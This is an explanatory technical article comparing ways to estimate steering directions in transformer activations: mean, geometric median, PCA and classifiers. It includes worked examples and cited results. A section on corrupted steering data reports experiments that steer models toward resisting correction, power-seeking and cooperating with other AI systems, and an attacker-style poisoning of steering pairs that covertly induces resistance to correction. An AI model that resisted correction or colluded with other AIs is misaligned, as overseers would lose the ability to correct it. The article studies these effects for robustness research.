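# Estimating bias and concept directions in transformer activations: the geometric median, PCA and linear classifiers compared

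## What a direction in a model's activations is and how it steers the model

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change its output. Subtracting the same list should push the output the other way. Researchers estimate the vector from examples that differ in one respect, using the mean, the geometric median, principal component analysis (PCA) or a linear classifier. These methods can produce vectors that point in different directions from the same examples, and the choice of method affects both how far the intended behaviour shifts and how much the model's other behaviour changes.

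Suppose an AI judge, a language model that scores answers from 1 to 10, receives a question and an answer and prints a 7. Someone then appends a note to the answer, "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". The score may fall even though the answer itself has not changed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used this note among other cues to study bias in such judges. To estimate a direction for this bias, one first needs to know where in the model to look.

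### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token.

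Steering relies on addition. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as computing something from the current vector and adding the result back. The vector at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus every contribution so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, which for the judge is the score.

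Attention in these models draws only on earlier text, so the activation at the last token can carry information from everything before it. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) records activations at the last token for this reason, and Xu and colleagues also record them there.

### Concepts as directions

An activation h is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of axes. Steering assumes that some of what a model represents corresponds to directions in that space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) states the usual version of this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that abstract concepts such as sentiment, grammatical number or harmfulness lie along approximately linear directions in the residual stream. If v is such a direction, with length one, then the dot product v·h (the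 sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how far the activation lies along it. A positive value suggests that the concept is present, and a negative value suggests its opposite.

The intuition is older than today's language models. Word embeddings give every word one fixed vector, and Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, recount that "man" minus "woman" comes out close to "king" minus "queen", as though a single displacement stood for gender wherever it occurred. To measure how closely two such displacements agree, researchers use cosine similarity:

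cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With thousands of axes, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical cosine between unrelated directions in Gemma 2-2B at about 0.02. A cosine of 0.12 is six times that but still corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees.

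Researchers have not settled how literally to take the hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) observes that they often assume it as background for a method, and that they cannot rule out that non-linear alternatives would work better unless they try those too. Li and colleagues found a limit to the version that gives each concept a single direction. They trained one classifier to tell true answers from false ones, then trained a second whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first. The second still did better than chance, so truth took up more than one direction in that model. A steering vector uses only one of those directions.

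### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

To find a direction for the reviewer note, one starts with contrast pairs: the same question and answer, once without the note and once with it. The judge processes both versions, and the researcher records the activation at a chosen layer and token and subtracts:

d = h(with note) − h(without note)

This d is the difference vector. The topic of the question, the quality of the answer and the wording of the judge's instructions affect both activations, so their effects largely cancel in the subtraction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) rely on the same cancellation in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

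It is never complete, though. The note also adds a percentage, the word "reviewers" and a few extra tokens, and d contains traces of all of them along with whatever lowers the score. Panickssery and colleagues reduced these traces by using multiple-choice questions whose two versions differ only in the final answer letter, A or B. The letter itself then affects the activations, and averaging removes that effect only if A and B are each the target answer about equally often. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a looser pair, in which the same writing request follows either "You are very accepting" or "You are very prejudiced". Some pairs show no bias at all. Xu and colleagues found that many cues did not change the score, and they estimated directions only from pairs whose score shifted past a two-point threshold.

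With invented activations of three numbers instead of thousands, the rest of the procedure fits in a few lines. Say the answer without the note gives h = (2, 1, 5) and the answer with the note gives (2, 4, 9). The difference vector is (0, 3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, v = (0, 0.6, 0.8). To steer, the researcher runs the judge on an answer without the note, replaces the activation at the chosen layer with

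h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. With α = 5 the new activation is (2, 4, 9), exactly what the note produced. With α = −5 the activation of the answer that carries the note goes back to (2, 1, 5).

Choosing v is harder with more than one pair, because their differences can vary. A second pair might give the difference (1, 2, 4) and a third (−2, 3, 3), and no single v matches them all. An estimator is a rule for turning many such vectors into one direction.

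Scaling v to length one separates the direction from the strength α, which makes estimators easier to compare within a model, but α is still not comparable between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the average variance per coordinate among texts of the same class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A push of 5 would therefore be very large in the Llama model and negligible in the Gemma model. They set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length instead.

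The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and got the largest effects around layer 13. Xu and colleagues intervene at the layer where activations with and without the bias separate best, so they use a criterion for detecting the bias to decide where to steer. Siddique and colleagues provide some support for this choice. In their model, the accuracy gain from steering appeared at about the same layer as clean separation.

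### The estimators and where they came from

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) expressed the common methods as different functions of the same contrast pairs. The mean difference is the average of the difference vectors. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the difference vectors, so a few unusual pairs shift it less than they shift the mean. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most (the first principal component). A linear classifier does not use the pairing. It separates the two groups of activations with a flat boundary, and its direction is perpendicular to that boundary.

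PCA has been used the longest for finding such directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, because some words have several uses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation) and different pairs carry different associations. The first principal component of the differences accounted for most of their variance. Bolukbasi and colleagues then removed that component from words that should be gender-neutral, such as occupation names.

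In June 2023, Li and colleagues compared two directions for steering LLaMA-7B towards more truthful answers. One was the perpendicular to a trained classifier's decision boundary, and the other was the vector from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. They applied both inside selected attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, rather than to the whole residual stream. The mean direction raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the classifier direction raised it to 34.8%.

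In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues applied PCA to language-model activations in *Representation Engineering*. They ran the model on prompts designed to bring out a concept, recorded the activations at the last token by default, took differences between them and kept the first principal component. They reported that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough. Turner and colleagues had meanwhile steered GPT-2-XL with the difference between two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and called the method contrastive activation addition. (Later papers often cite this work under the surname Rimsky.) Siddique and colleagues returned to the original subject of social bias, applying PCA of activation differences to biases such as age and race. Xu and colleagues brought the geometric median into the comparison because it resists outliers.

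### Detecting, causing and undoing

A direction v for the reviewer note could be used in three ways. It could detect the note's influence if we compute v·h and flag high values. In the three-number example, the two activations give 4.6 and 9.6, so a threshold of 7 separates them. It could also cause the bias, if adding αv to the activation for an answer without the note lowers the score. Finally, it could undo the bias, if subtracting αv from the activation for an answer with the note restores the score.

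Zou and colleagues made similar distinctions in 2023, proposing separate experiments for correlation, manipulation, removal (whether the behaviour depends on this activity) and recovery (whether putting the activity back restores the behaviour). They also warned that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it.

Undoing looks like causing with the sign reversed, and it is, as long as somebody knows which answers carry the bias. In ordinary use nobody does. Subtracting 5v from the clean activation (2, 1, 5) gives (2, −2, 1), an overcorrection. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, raise this problem for gender bias and scale the correction to each input:

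h′ = h − (v·h)v

Both toy activations then become (2, −1.76, 1.32), so they no longer differ, but neither matches the clean answer's original activation. How well a direction detects bias does not determine how well removing it reduces bias. In two of the models that Cyberey and colleagues tested, Qwen-1.8B and OLMo-2-7B, the mean difference had the same correlation, 0.88, with the model's lean towards female or male answers. Removing it cut the bias score from 0.53 to 0.14 in Qwen, but only from 0.63 to 0.47 in OLMo.

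A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering the model towards it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts in two Gemma models. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. The classifier and the mean difference were nearly tied, at 0.940 and 0.942. For steering, another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance and fluency combined. The mean difference scored 0.239 and the classifier 0.098, both far below the 0.894 achieved by asking for the concept in the prompt.

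A direction that detects a concept well can steer badly, because a detector can use anything that goes along with the concept. If part of the activation encodes the percent sign in "87%", a classifier can detect the note almost perfectly from that alone, but adding more of that part may not change the score at all. Sadeghi and Becker tested this difference between detection and steering with a graded series of directions, from one that adjusts for how activations vary within each group (similar to a classifier) to the plain mean difference. They compared all the directions at the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best with directions nearer the mean difference than detection did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

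The mean difference can also separate two kinds of input without steering the model as intended. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The mean difference separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code-formatting marks, they found a direction that both detected the behaviour and switched it off on every test query. They derived that direction from the model's output vocabulary, and a direction built from activations for the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar failure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using conflicting instructions about format and style. The mean-based direction that best separated the cases steered the model weakly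 and caused refusals and repetition.

Part of the explanation may be that many different directions can detect a concept well. Galeone and colleagues built two nearly perfect detectors for invented entities, and the cosine between them was only 0.11. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting classifiers to directions with a large effect on later computation improved steering substantially, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. If many directions detect a concept about equally well, a high detection score is little help in choosing which estimator to steer with.

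## The mean and the geometric median of activation differences

The mean difference and the geometric median each replace the difference vectors d₁, …, dₙ from n contrast pairs with a single point v that lies close to all of them, but they add up the distances differently. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances,

‖d₁ − v‖² + ‖d₂ − v‖² + … + ‖dₙ − v‖²

and the geometric median minimises the sum of the distances themselves,

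‖d₁ − v‖ + ‖d₂ − v‖ + … + ‖dₙ − v‖

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the difference vectors, while the geometric median minimizes the sum of the distances themselves. A difference vector 10 units from a candidate point v adds 100 to the first sum and 10 to the second. Squaring gives distant vectors far more influence, so one unusual pair can move the mean a long way.

For example, five pairs might give the difference vectors (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 10). The first four show a shift of 2 along the first axis, with a little noise on the second. The fifth might come from a faulty pair, such as one where the script that added the reviewer note also deleted half the answer. The geometric median of the five is (2, 0), which matches the typical shift, while the mean is (2, 2), which points 45 degrees away from it.

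| Candidate v | Sum of squared distances | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the mean | 82 | 16 |
| (2, 0), the geometric median | 102 | 12 |

Scaled to length one, the mean becomes (0.71, 0.71), so steering with it pushes the activation as far along the noisy axis as along the one that matters. If the fifth vector were (2, 1000), the mean would be (2, 200), more than 89 degrees off, and the geometric median would still be (2, 0). (PCA gives (0, 1) for the original five, because they vary only along the second axis.)

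### The mean as the best constant shift

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the average of the paired differences equals the average activation of one group minus the average activation of the other. Changing which activations are paired therefore doesn't change the mean difference, although pairing still helps when building the dataset.

Pairing does affect the geometric median. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Suppose three activations are 1, 2 and 9 with the concept, and their partners without it are 0, 0 and 8. The paired differences are 1, 2 and 1, so their median is 1, but the medians of the two groups are 2 and 0, which differ by 2. Xu and colleagues take the geometric median of the paired differences.

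Im and Li proved that the mean difference is the best constant shift in a specific sense. Suppose we add the same vector v to the activation of every example that lacks the target behaviour, then measure how far each result lands from its partner that has the behaviour. The mean difference is the v that makes the average squared miss as small as possible. To see why, write m for the mean and expand the squared distance around it:

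‖d − v‖² = ‖d − m‖² + 2(d − m)·(m − v) + ‖m − v‖²

When we average over all pairs, the middle term vanishes because d − m averages to zero. The first term does not depend on v, so we only need to minimise the last term, which is zero exactly when v = m. In the five-vector example, the average squared distance is 16.4 at the mean and 20.4 at (2, 0). The difference of 4 is the squared distance between those two points.

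The proof depends on squaring the distances. If we measure error by unsquared distance, the geometric median is the best shift by definition. So the theorem is not a reason to prefer the mean when some pairs are faulty, and Im and Li warn that outliers can make the mean a poor shift for individual examples.

A more serious limitation is that distance between activations does not measure how much the output changes. The squared error counts a miss of length 1 equally in every direction, but the later layers may respond strongly to a change in one direction and hardly at all in another. Suppose that only the first axis in the example affects the judge's score. Then (2, 2) and (2, 0) change the score by the same amount, even though their squared errors differ. If the second axis also affected whether the judge prints a readable number, (2, 2) could disrupt the output much more than (2, 0). The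 theorem applies in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which vector steers better.

The objective also covers only examples that lack the behaviour. When Im and Li steered the model on questions where it already favoured the target answer, adding the mean difference made that answer less likely for all seven behaviours they tested.

### Equal pull and Weiszfeld's algorithm

One way to picture the difference between the estimators is to treat v as a ring tied to every difference vector. For the mean, the ties are springs, and a spring stretched ten times as far pulls ten times as hard. For the geometric median, every tie pulls with the same force however long it is. The ring comes to rest where the pulls cancel. For the mean, that condition is

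(d₁ − v) + … + (dₙ − v) = 0

and for the geometric median, as long as v does not coincide with one of the difference vectors, it is

(d₁ − v)/‖d₁ − v‖ + … + (dₙ − v)/‖dₙ − v‖ = 0

Dividing by the distance gives every pull a length of one. In the example, (2, 1) and (2, 10) each pull a ring at (2, 0) upwards with force 1, and (2, −1) pulls it downwards with force 1, which leaves a net upward force of 1. The two difference vectors at (2, 0) can together resist a force of up to 2, so the ring stays where it is. Moving the faulty vector from (2, 10) to (2, 1000) changes none of these forces.

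No general formula gives the geometric median directly, so software approaches it in steps. The usual method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, rearranges the second balance condition into a weighted average:

v_new = (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = 1/‖dᵢ − v_old‖

It works as follows:

1. Start from a guess, such as the mean.
2. Measure the distance from the guess to each difference vector.
3. Give each difference vector a weight of one divided by that distance.
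4. Take the weighted average as the new guess.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the guess barely moves.

The first guess is the mean, (2, 2), and its distances to the five vectors are 2, 1, 3, 2 and 8. The weights are 0.5, 1, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.125, so the faulty vector has an eighth of the weight of (2, 1). The new guess is (2, 0.78). The next six steps bring the second coordinate to 0.65, 0.50, 0.35, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.08, and each later step roughly halves it.

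As the guess approaches (2, 0), two of the distances approach zero and their weights grow without limit. A guess that landed exactly on a difference vector would cause a division by zero, so practical versions treat that case separately. Xu and colleagues run the algorithm with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and stop after at most 200 steps. They probably used the difference vectors as they are, as in their formal definition, although their implementation notes call the inputs "centered". Subtracting the average from every difference vector would make the mean zero, so it would have no direction.

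The geometric median always exists. It is unique unless all the points lie on one line, as Heilmann and Ochs (2026) note in *Euclidean Distance-based Flow Matching*, a paper on training image generators with imperfect data. The five vectors above lie on one line, but their geometric median is still unique because an odd number of points has a single middle one. With an even number of vectors on a line, every point between the middle two can be a geometric median.

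### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data whose replacement can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one of n vectors is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n. Heilmann and Ochs give the geometric median's breakdown point as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, which is 3 vectors out of 5 or 50 out of 100. This is why people describe it as 50%.

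The figure follows from the equal pulls. If the faulty vectors dragged v very far away, the sound vectors would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, each with force 1. As long as the sound vectors outnumber the faulty ones, their combined pull would be stronger and v would move back.

A breakdown point tells us when the error stays finite, but it does not tell us how large the error is. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, give a bound. They study training spread over many machines, some of which send false updates, but the geometry is the same. If B of n vectors are faulty, the geometric median lies no further from the mean of the sound vectors than

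2(1 + B/(n − 2B)) × (average distance of the sound vectors from their own mean)

With 100 vectors, the factor in the bound is 2.25 if 10 are faulty, 2.67 if 20 are, 6 if 40 are and 51 if 49 are. The bound doesn't depend on where the faulty vectors lie.

With activations, though, the second factor can be large. Suppose the true shift has length 10 and each of 4,096 coordinates carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A typical difference vector lies about √4,096 = 64 from the mean, more than six times the length of the shift. With 10% of the vectors faulty, the bound allows an error of 144. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound is of little use here.

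High dimension also weakens the median's protection against outliers. Weiszfeld's weights depend only on each difference vector's distance from the centre. When noise in thousands of coordinates puts every vector about equally far away, the weights are nearly equal and the median is close to the mean. A faulty vector loses influence only if it is further from the centre than the other vectors usually are.

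Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested this situation. They generated points with 500 coordinates and standard noise, so that a typical point lay about 22 units from the true mean. They then replaced some of the points with a tight cluster about as far from the true mean, all in one direction. No point in the cluster is unusual in its distance, but when the cluster contains 10% of the points, the sample mean moves about 2.2 units towards it.

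The geometric median did considerably worse than the best robust methods in this test, and at high levels of corruption it did worse than the plain mean. This can happen because Weiszfeld's algorithm gives more weight to points closer to the estimate. Once the estimate has moved some way towards the cluster of corrupted points, those points are closer to it than the sound points and get more weight. On uncorrupted data, the geometric median and the mean had about the same error.

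### When the two differ in practice

The mean and the geometric median usually agree, on the evidence so far. Xu and colleagues compared them on difference vectors from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, for three of the cues that lower a judge's score. The average cosine similarity was 0.98, or an angle of about 11 degrees. They treated the two as near-duplicates and used only the geometric median for steering, so we cannot tell from their results on judges whether it steers better than the mean.

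Sparse autoencoders are networks that decompose an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Subtracting a central point from the activations first makes these networks train better. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compared the mean and the geometric median for this purpose in a larger set of 19 models, which covered language, images, proteins and genomes. In 15 of them, the two points were so close that the choice made no difference.

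The other four models were two DINOv3 vision models and two ModernBERT text encoders. In these, a small number of tokens had extremely long activations, which made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of the four models, these tokens also changed the mean's direction, giving it a cosine similarity of between 0.29 and 0.72 with the geometric median, or an angle of roughly 44 to 73 degrees.

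In the autoencoders for those models, Simon and colleagues measured the share of features that never became active at the start of training. The share was between 59% and 92% after they subtracted the mean, and at most 2.3% after they subtracted the geometric median, which they computed from only 500 tokens. In three of the four models, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing.

These were whole activations, however, whereas a steering vector is computed from differences between activations. If both members of a contrast pair have the same extreme values in the same coordinates, subtraction removes them. Also, when only one token is recorded per example, a token with an extremely long activation enters the data only if it is in the recorded position. Extreme difference vectors can still arise, for instance from a malformed prompt, but the 4 in 19 figure does not estimate how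 often they do.

Simon and colleagues found that simpler robust methods gave essentially the same result as the geometric median on their four problem models. These included taking the median of each coordinate separately and using a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. They preferred the geometric median partly because, they say, it is affine-equivariant, meaning that if the data are stretched or skewed, the estimate moves with them. The mean has this property, but the geometric median has it only for shifts, rotations and uniform changes of scale. If a model has a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, those coordinates dominate the distances used to compute the geometric median, and rescaling them can change where it lies.

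### Steering with corrupted data

Researchers often generate contrast pairs automatically, so some are likely to be wrong. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, measured how much this matters for the mean difference. They steered three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters towards six behaviours, such as seeking wealth or resisting correction. For each behaviour they had 1,000 contrast pairs, of which they used 800 to compute the vector and 200 to test it. They measured how much the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour over the one that did not, and they corrupted the training pairs in three ways:

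- **Random text.** They replaced some examples with strings of random characters of similar length.
- **Wrong labels.** They swapped the two members of some pairs.
- **Another behaviour.** They replaced some pairs with pairs for a different behaviour, as an attacker might.

Steering mostly held up under all three kinds of corruption until the corrupted share passed 10% to 20%. Random text had little effect on it even at higher levels, while wrong labels clearly weakened it above 20%. In both cases the vector became shorter but kept nearly the same direction.

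Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Swapping the members of a pair turns d into −d. If a share p of otherwise typical pairs has the wrong label, the mean difference becomes

(1 − p)m − pm = (1 − 2p)m

With 20% of the labels wrong, the vector keeps 60% of its length, and with 40% wrong it keeps 20%. Its direction does not change. If a fraction p of the pairs are instead random text with no consistent difference between the two sides, the vector shrinks less, to (1 − p)m.

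Anderson and colleagues chose the steering strength on the clean vector and kept it fixed, so a shorter vector meant weaker steering. They point out that tuning the strength after computing the vector can undo nearly all of this damage. Xu and colleagues do this by scaling every vector to length one and then searching for the best α.

Adding pairs from another behaviour changes the direction of the steering vector, and rescaling cannot repair that. The damage was greatest when the two behaviours had opposed steering vectors. For example, the vectors for cooperating with other AI systems and for resisting correction had a cosine similarity of −0.67. Mixing pairs for resisting correction into the cooperation data weakened cooperation and, in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, also induced resistance to correction. When the two vectors were similar, the intended behaviour changed less and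 sometimes became stronger, but the vector still pushed the model towards the other behaviour. This could be more worrying in practice, because someone who checks only the intended behaviour would see nothing wrong.

In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues added artificial outliers directly to the activations to rotate the vector by a chosen angle. Steering still worked after moderate rotations, although results varied widely between runs. The 11-degree angle between the mean and the geometric median in Xu and colleagues' data may therefore make little practical difference.

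### Robust alternatives to the mean

Anderson and colleagues also tried replacing the mean with robust estimators, and a method by Lee and Valiant helped most. In Anderson and colleagues' simplified description, the method uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, gives points outside that part less weight the further away they are, and averages again. It had almost no effect on clean data. With up to about 30% random text, it matched the result from the uncorrupted pairs alone. It also removed much of the harm from wrong labels and from opposed behaviours.

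With wrong labels, it helped mainly by restoring the vector's length. The angle stayed about the same as with the corrupted mean, so a researcher who tunes α would gain less from it. It could also make the vector worse when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. In one case, with power-seeking pairs mixed into wealth-seeking data, it discounted the uncorrupted examples and moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour.

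The other robust estimators tested were median-of-means, quantum entropy scoring and coordinate-wise pruning. Median-of-means averages the data in batches and takes the median of the batch averages, while quantum entropy scoring tries to identify and remove outliers. All three did worse than Lee and Valiant's method, and most gave almost the same result as the corrupted mean. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Corruption still did harm when the training data was increased to about 8,000 pairs.

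The geometric median is not among the estimators they name. They picked methods that had done well in Anderson and Phillips's earlier benchmark, where the geometric median had not done well. In one of the benchmark's tests on real data, which mixed dog pictures into a set of cat pictures, only quantum entropy scoring and median-of-means clearly beat the plain mean.

That record is a reason to doubt the geometric median, but it doesn't settle how well it would do on steering data. A simplified version of Lee and Valiant's method also failed the clustered-outlier test but then did well on language-model embeddings, while quantum entropy scoring did well in the benchmark but failed on steering data. The geometry suggests that the result depends on how widely the difference vectors scatter around the typical shift. If they lie close to it, mislabelled pairs are far from the rest and the geometric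 median largely discounts them. If the scatter is much larger than the shift, all the pairs are about equally far from the centre and the geometric median stays near the corrupted mean.

The mean and the geometric median have the same target when the data are symmetric around their mean. However, Heilmann and Ochs warn that under some contamination the mean can be closer than the geometric median to the mean of the clean data. This can happen when the clean data are lopsided. Suppose a cue shifts the activation by 5 in four pairs and by 0 in the other six, so the mean shift is 2 and the median is 0. Adding one faulty pair with a shift of 13 raises the mean to 3 and leaves the median at 0, so the mean is closer to the clean mean of 2.

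In this example the geometric median discards the effect because the cue worked in only a minority of pairs. This could easily happen with judges too, although Xu and colleagues' two-point threshold for pairs reduces the risk.

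## Principal component analysis of activation differences

Whereas the mean and the geometric median each summarise the difference vectors with a point, principal component analysis (PCA) fits the line with the smallest total squared distance to them. The direction of that line is the first principal component. PCA can also find further directions, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, but a steering vector normally uses only the first.

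The first principal component depends on whether the fitted line must pass through the mean of the data, as in textbook PCA, or through the origin, as in some steering methods. The four sound vectors from the earlier example, (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), lie in a vertical column. The best line through their mean runs up the column, so the component is (0, 1). The best line through the origin runs along the first axis, so the component is (1, 0), which is the shift that all four pairs share.

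### What subtracting the mean removes

Let w be a direction of length one, so that w·d is how far a difference vector d lies along it. For a line through the origin, Pythagoras gives

‖d‖² = (w·d)² + (distance from d to the line)²

The left side does not depend on w, so the line with the smallest average squared distance is the one with the largest average of (w·d)². *Principal Component Analysis for Multivariate Extremes* (2026) sets out the same equivalence. If we first subtract the mean μ from every difference vector, the average of (w·d)² becomes the variance of w·d, and the component is the direction of greatest variance, as in the usual definition of PCA.

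Two matrices hold these quantities for every direction at once. The covariance Σ is the average of (d − μ)(d − μ)ᵀ, and the second moment M is the average of ddᵀ, the table of products of all pairs of entries in d. PCA returns the leading eigenvector of one or the other, meaning the direction that the matrix stretches most without turning it. To relate the two, write each difference vector as d = μ + e, where e averages to zero. Then

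ddᵀ = μμᵀ + μeᵀ + eμᵀ + eeᵀ

and the two middle terms vanish when we average over all pairs, which leaves

M = Σ + μμᵀ

Along a direction w, the extra term is (w·μ)², which is largest when w points along the mean shift μ and zero when w is perpendicular to it. PCA therefore favours the direction of the shift if the mean is left in, and subtracting the mean removes exactly this effect.

For steering, μ is the mean difference, the part of the effect the pairs share. Σ describes only how the differences vary between pairs. *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026), a robotics paper, addresses the same problem when it uses a set of proposed motions to estimate how a jointed object can move. The proposals nearly agree, so subtracting their average would leave mostly errors. The paper keeps the average on the grounds that "deterministic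 progress is signal, not bias".

### Four procedures called PCA

Researchers who study steering apply PCA to at least four different sets of vectors, and which set they use can matter more than whether they use PCA or another estimator.

One option is to ignore the pairing and apply PCA to the raw activations of both groups together. Im and Li include this version in their comparison. To see what it finds, write m for the midpoint of a pair, so that its two members are m + d/2 and m − d/2. The covariance of all the activations is then

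C + M/4

where C is the covariance of the midpoints. C contains whatever varies from one question to the next, such as the topic and the quality of the answer. If that variation is larger than the effect of the concept, the first component follows the topic or something like it. Xu and colleagues saw this in their judges. The main components of the raw activations, which covered more than 80% of the variance, left activations with and without the bias mixed together. (A PCA plot in the same paper does show biased activations away from the rest, but it includes only those from pairs whose score moved.)

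Taking differences removes C. An ordinary PCA routine then subtracts the mean of the difference vectors and returns the leading direction of Σ. Siddique and colleagues skip this subtraction. Their steering vector is the unit vector w that maximises ‖Xw‖², where each row of X is a difference vector, so it is the leading direction of M. They note that the mean difference has a similar effect, which is consistent with M containing the mean.

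The fourth procedure centres each pair on its own midpoint. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied judges, offer it in their steering software EasySteer under the name "Center PCA". Subtracting the midpoint turns the two members of a pair into d/2 and −d/2. These add up to zero, so the full set already has a mean of zero and a routine that subtracts the mean changes nothing. Their contributions to the second moment are equal:

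(d/2)(d/2)ᵀ + (−d/2)(−d/2)ᵀ = ddᵀ/2

Averaging this over all 2n vectors gives M/4, which has the same eigenvectors as M. Centring pairs on their midpoints therefore gives the same component as using the differences without subtracting their mean. EasySteer also has a "Diff PCA" option, which applies PCA to the differences. The two options are equivalent unless the PCA routine behind "Diff PCA" subtracts the mean, in which case they can return perpendicular vectors from the same data.

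The table gives the angle between each principal component and the first axis, the direction of the typical shift. The components are computed from the five difference vectors, with and without the faulty one.

| Vectors given to PCA | Matrix | With (2, 10) | Without (2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | C + M/4 | depends on the midpoints | depends on the midpoints |
| Differences, mean subtracted | Σ | 90° | 90° |
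| Differences, nothing subtracted | M | 77° | 0° |
| Pairs centred on their midpoints | M/4 | 77° | 0° |

### Reversing half the pairs

Another way to keep the shift is to reverse some of the differences before running PCA. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, following Zou and colleagues. To find a vector that controls how long a model deliberates, they paired a short and a long solution to the same mathematics problem. They subtracted the long solution's activation from the short one's in half of the pairs, and the short from the long in the other half.

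Reversing a share p of the pairs has the same effect on the mean as giving them wrong labels: it shrinks to (1 − 2p)μ. The second moment M stays the same, since (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ, so the covariance becomes

M − (1 − 2p)²μμᵀ = Σ + 4p(1 − p)μμᵀ

When p = 0.5 this equals M, so a routine that subtracts the mean gives the same component as one that doesn't. In practice the match is only approximate, because the two halves of a real dataset have slightly different averages. The fraction reversed doesn't have to be exactly half, since reversing 40% of the pairs keeps 96% of the extra term.

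Wrong labels don't change M, so PCA without subtraction finds the same line however many labels are wrong. With subtraction, wrong labels can even improve the result. Suppose a large dataset has the same spread as the four sound vectors, and someone swaps 10% of the labels at random. This adds 0.36 of the squared shift, or 1.44, to the variance along the first axis. The variance along the second axis is only 0.5, so the component changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

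### When the component follows the shift

Nunes (2026), in *Large Signal Libraries*, gives an exact condition. The paper is about combining trading signals, but the result holds for any set of vectors with a non-zero mean. Split each difference vector into a part along the direction of the mean, with signed length a, and a remainder u perpendicular to it. Without subtraction, the first component is the mean direction if and only if two things hold:

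1. The average of a times u is zero, so the size of the shift is unrelated to the perpendicular variation.
2. The average of a² is larger than the variance of u in any single direction.

Since a averages to ‖μ‖, the second requirement is

‖μ‖² + variance of a > largest perpendicular variance

Subtracting the mean leaves the first requirement unchanged and removes ‖μ‖² from the second. For the four sound vectors, ‖μ‖² is 4, the variance of a is 0 and the largest perpendicular variance is 0.5. The condition holds without subtraction (4 > 0.5) and fails with it (0 < 0.5).

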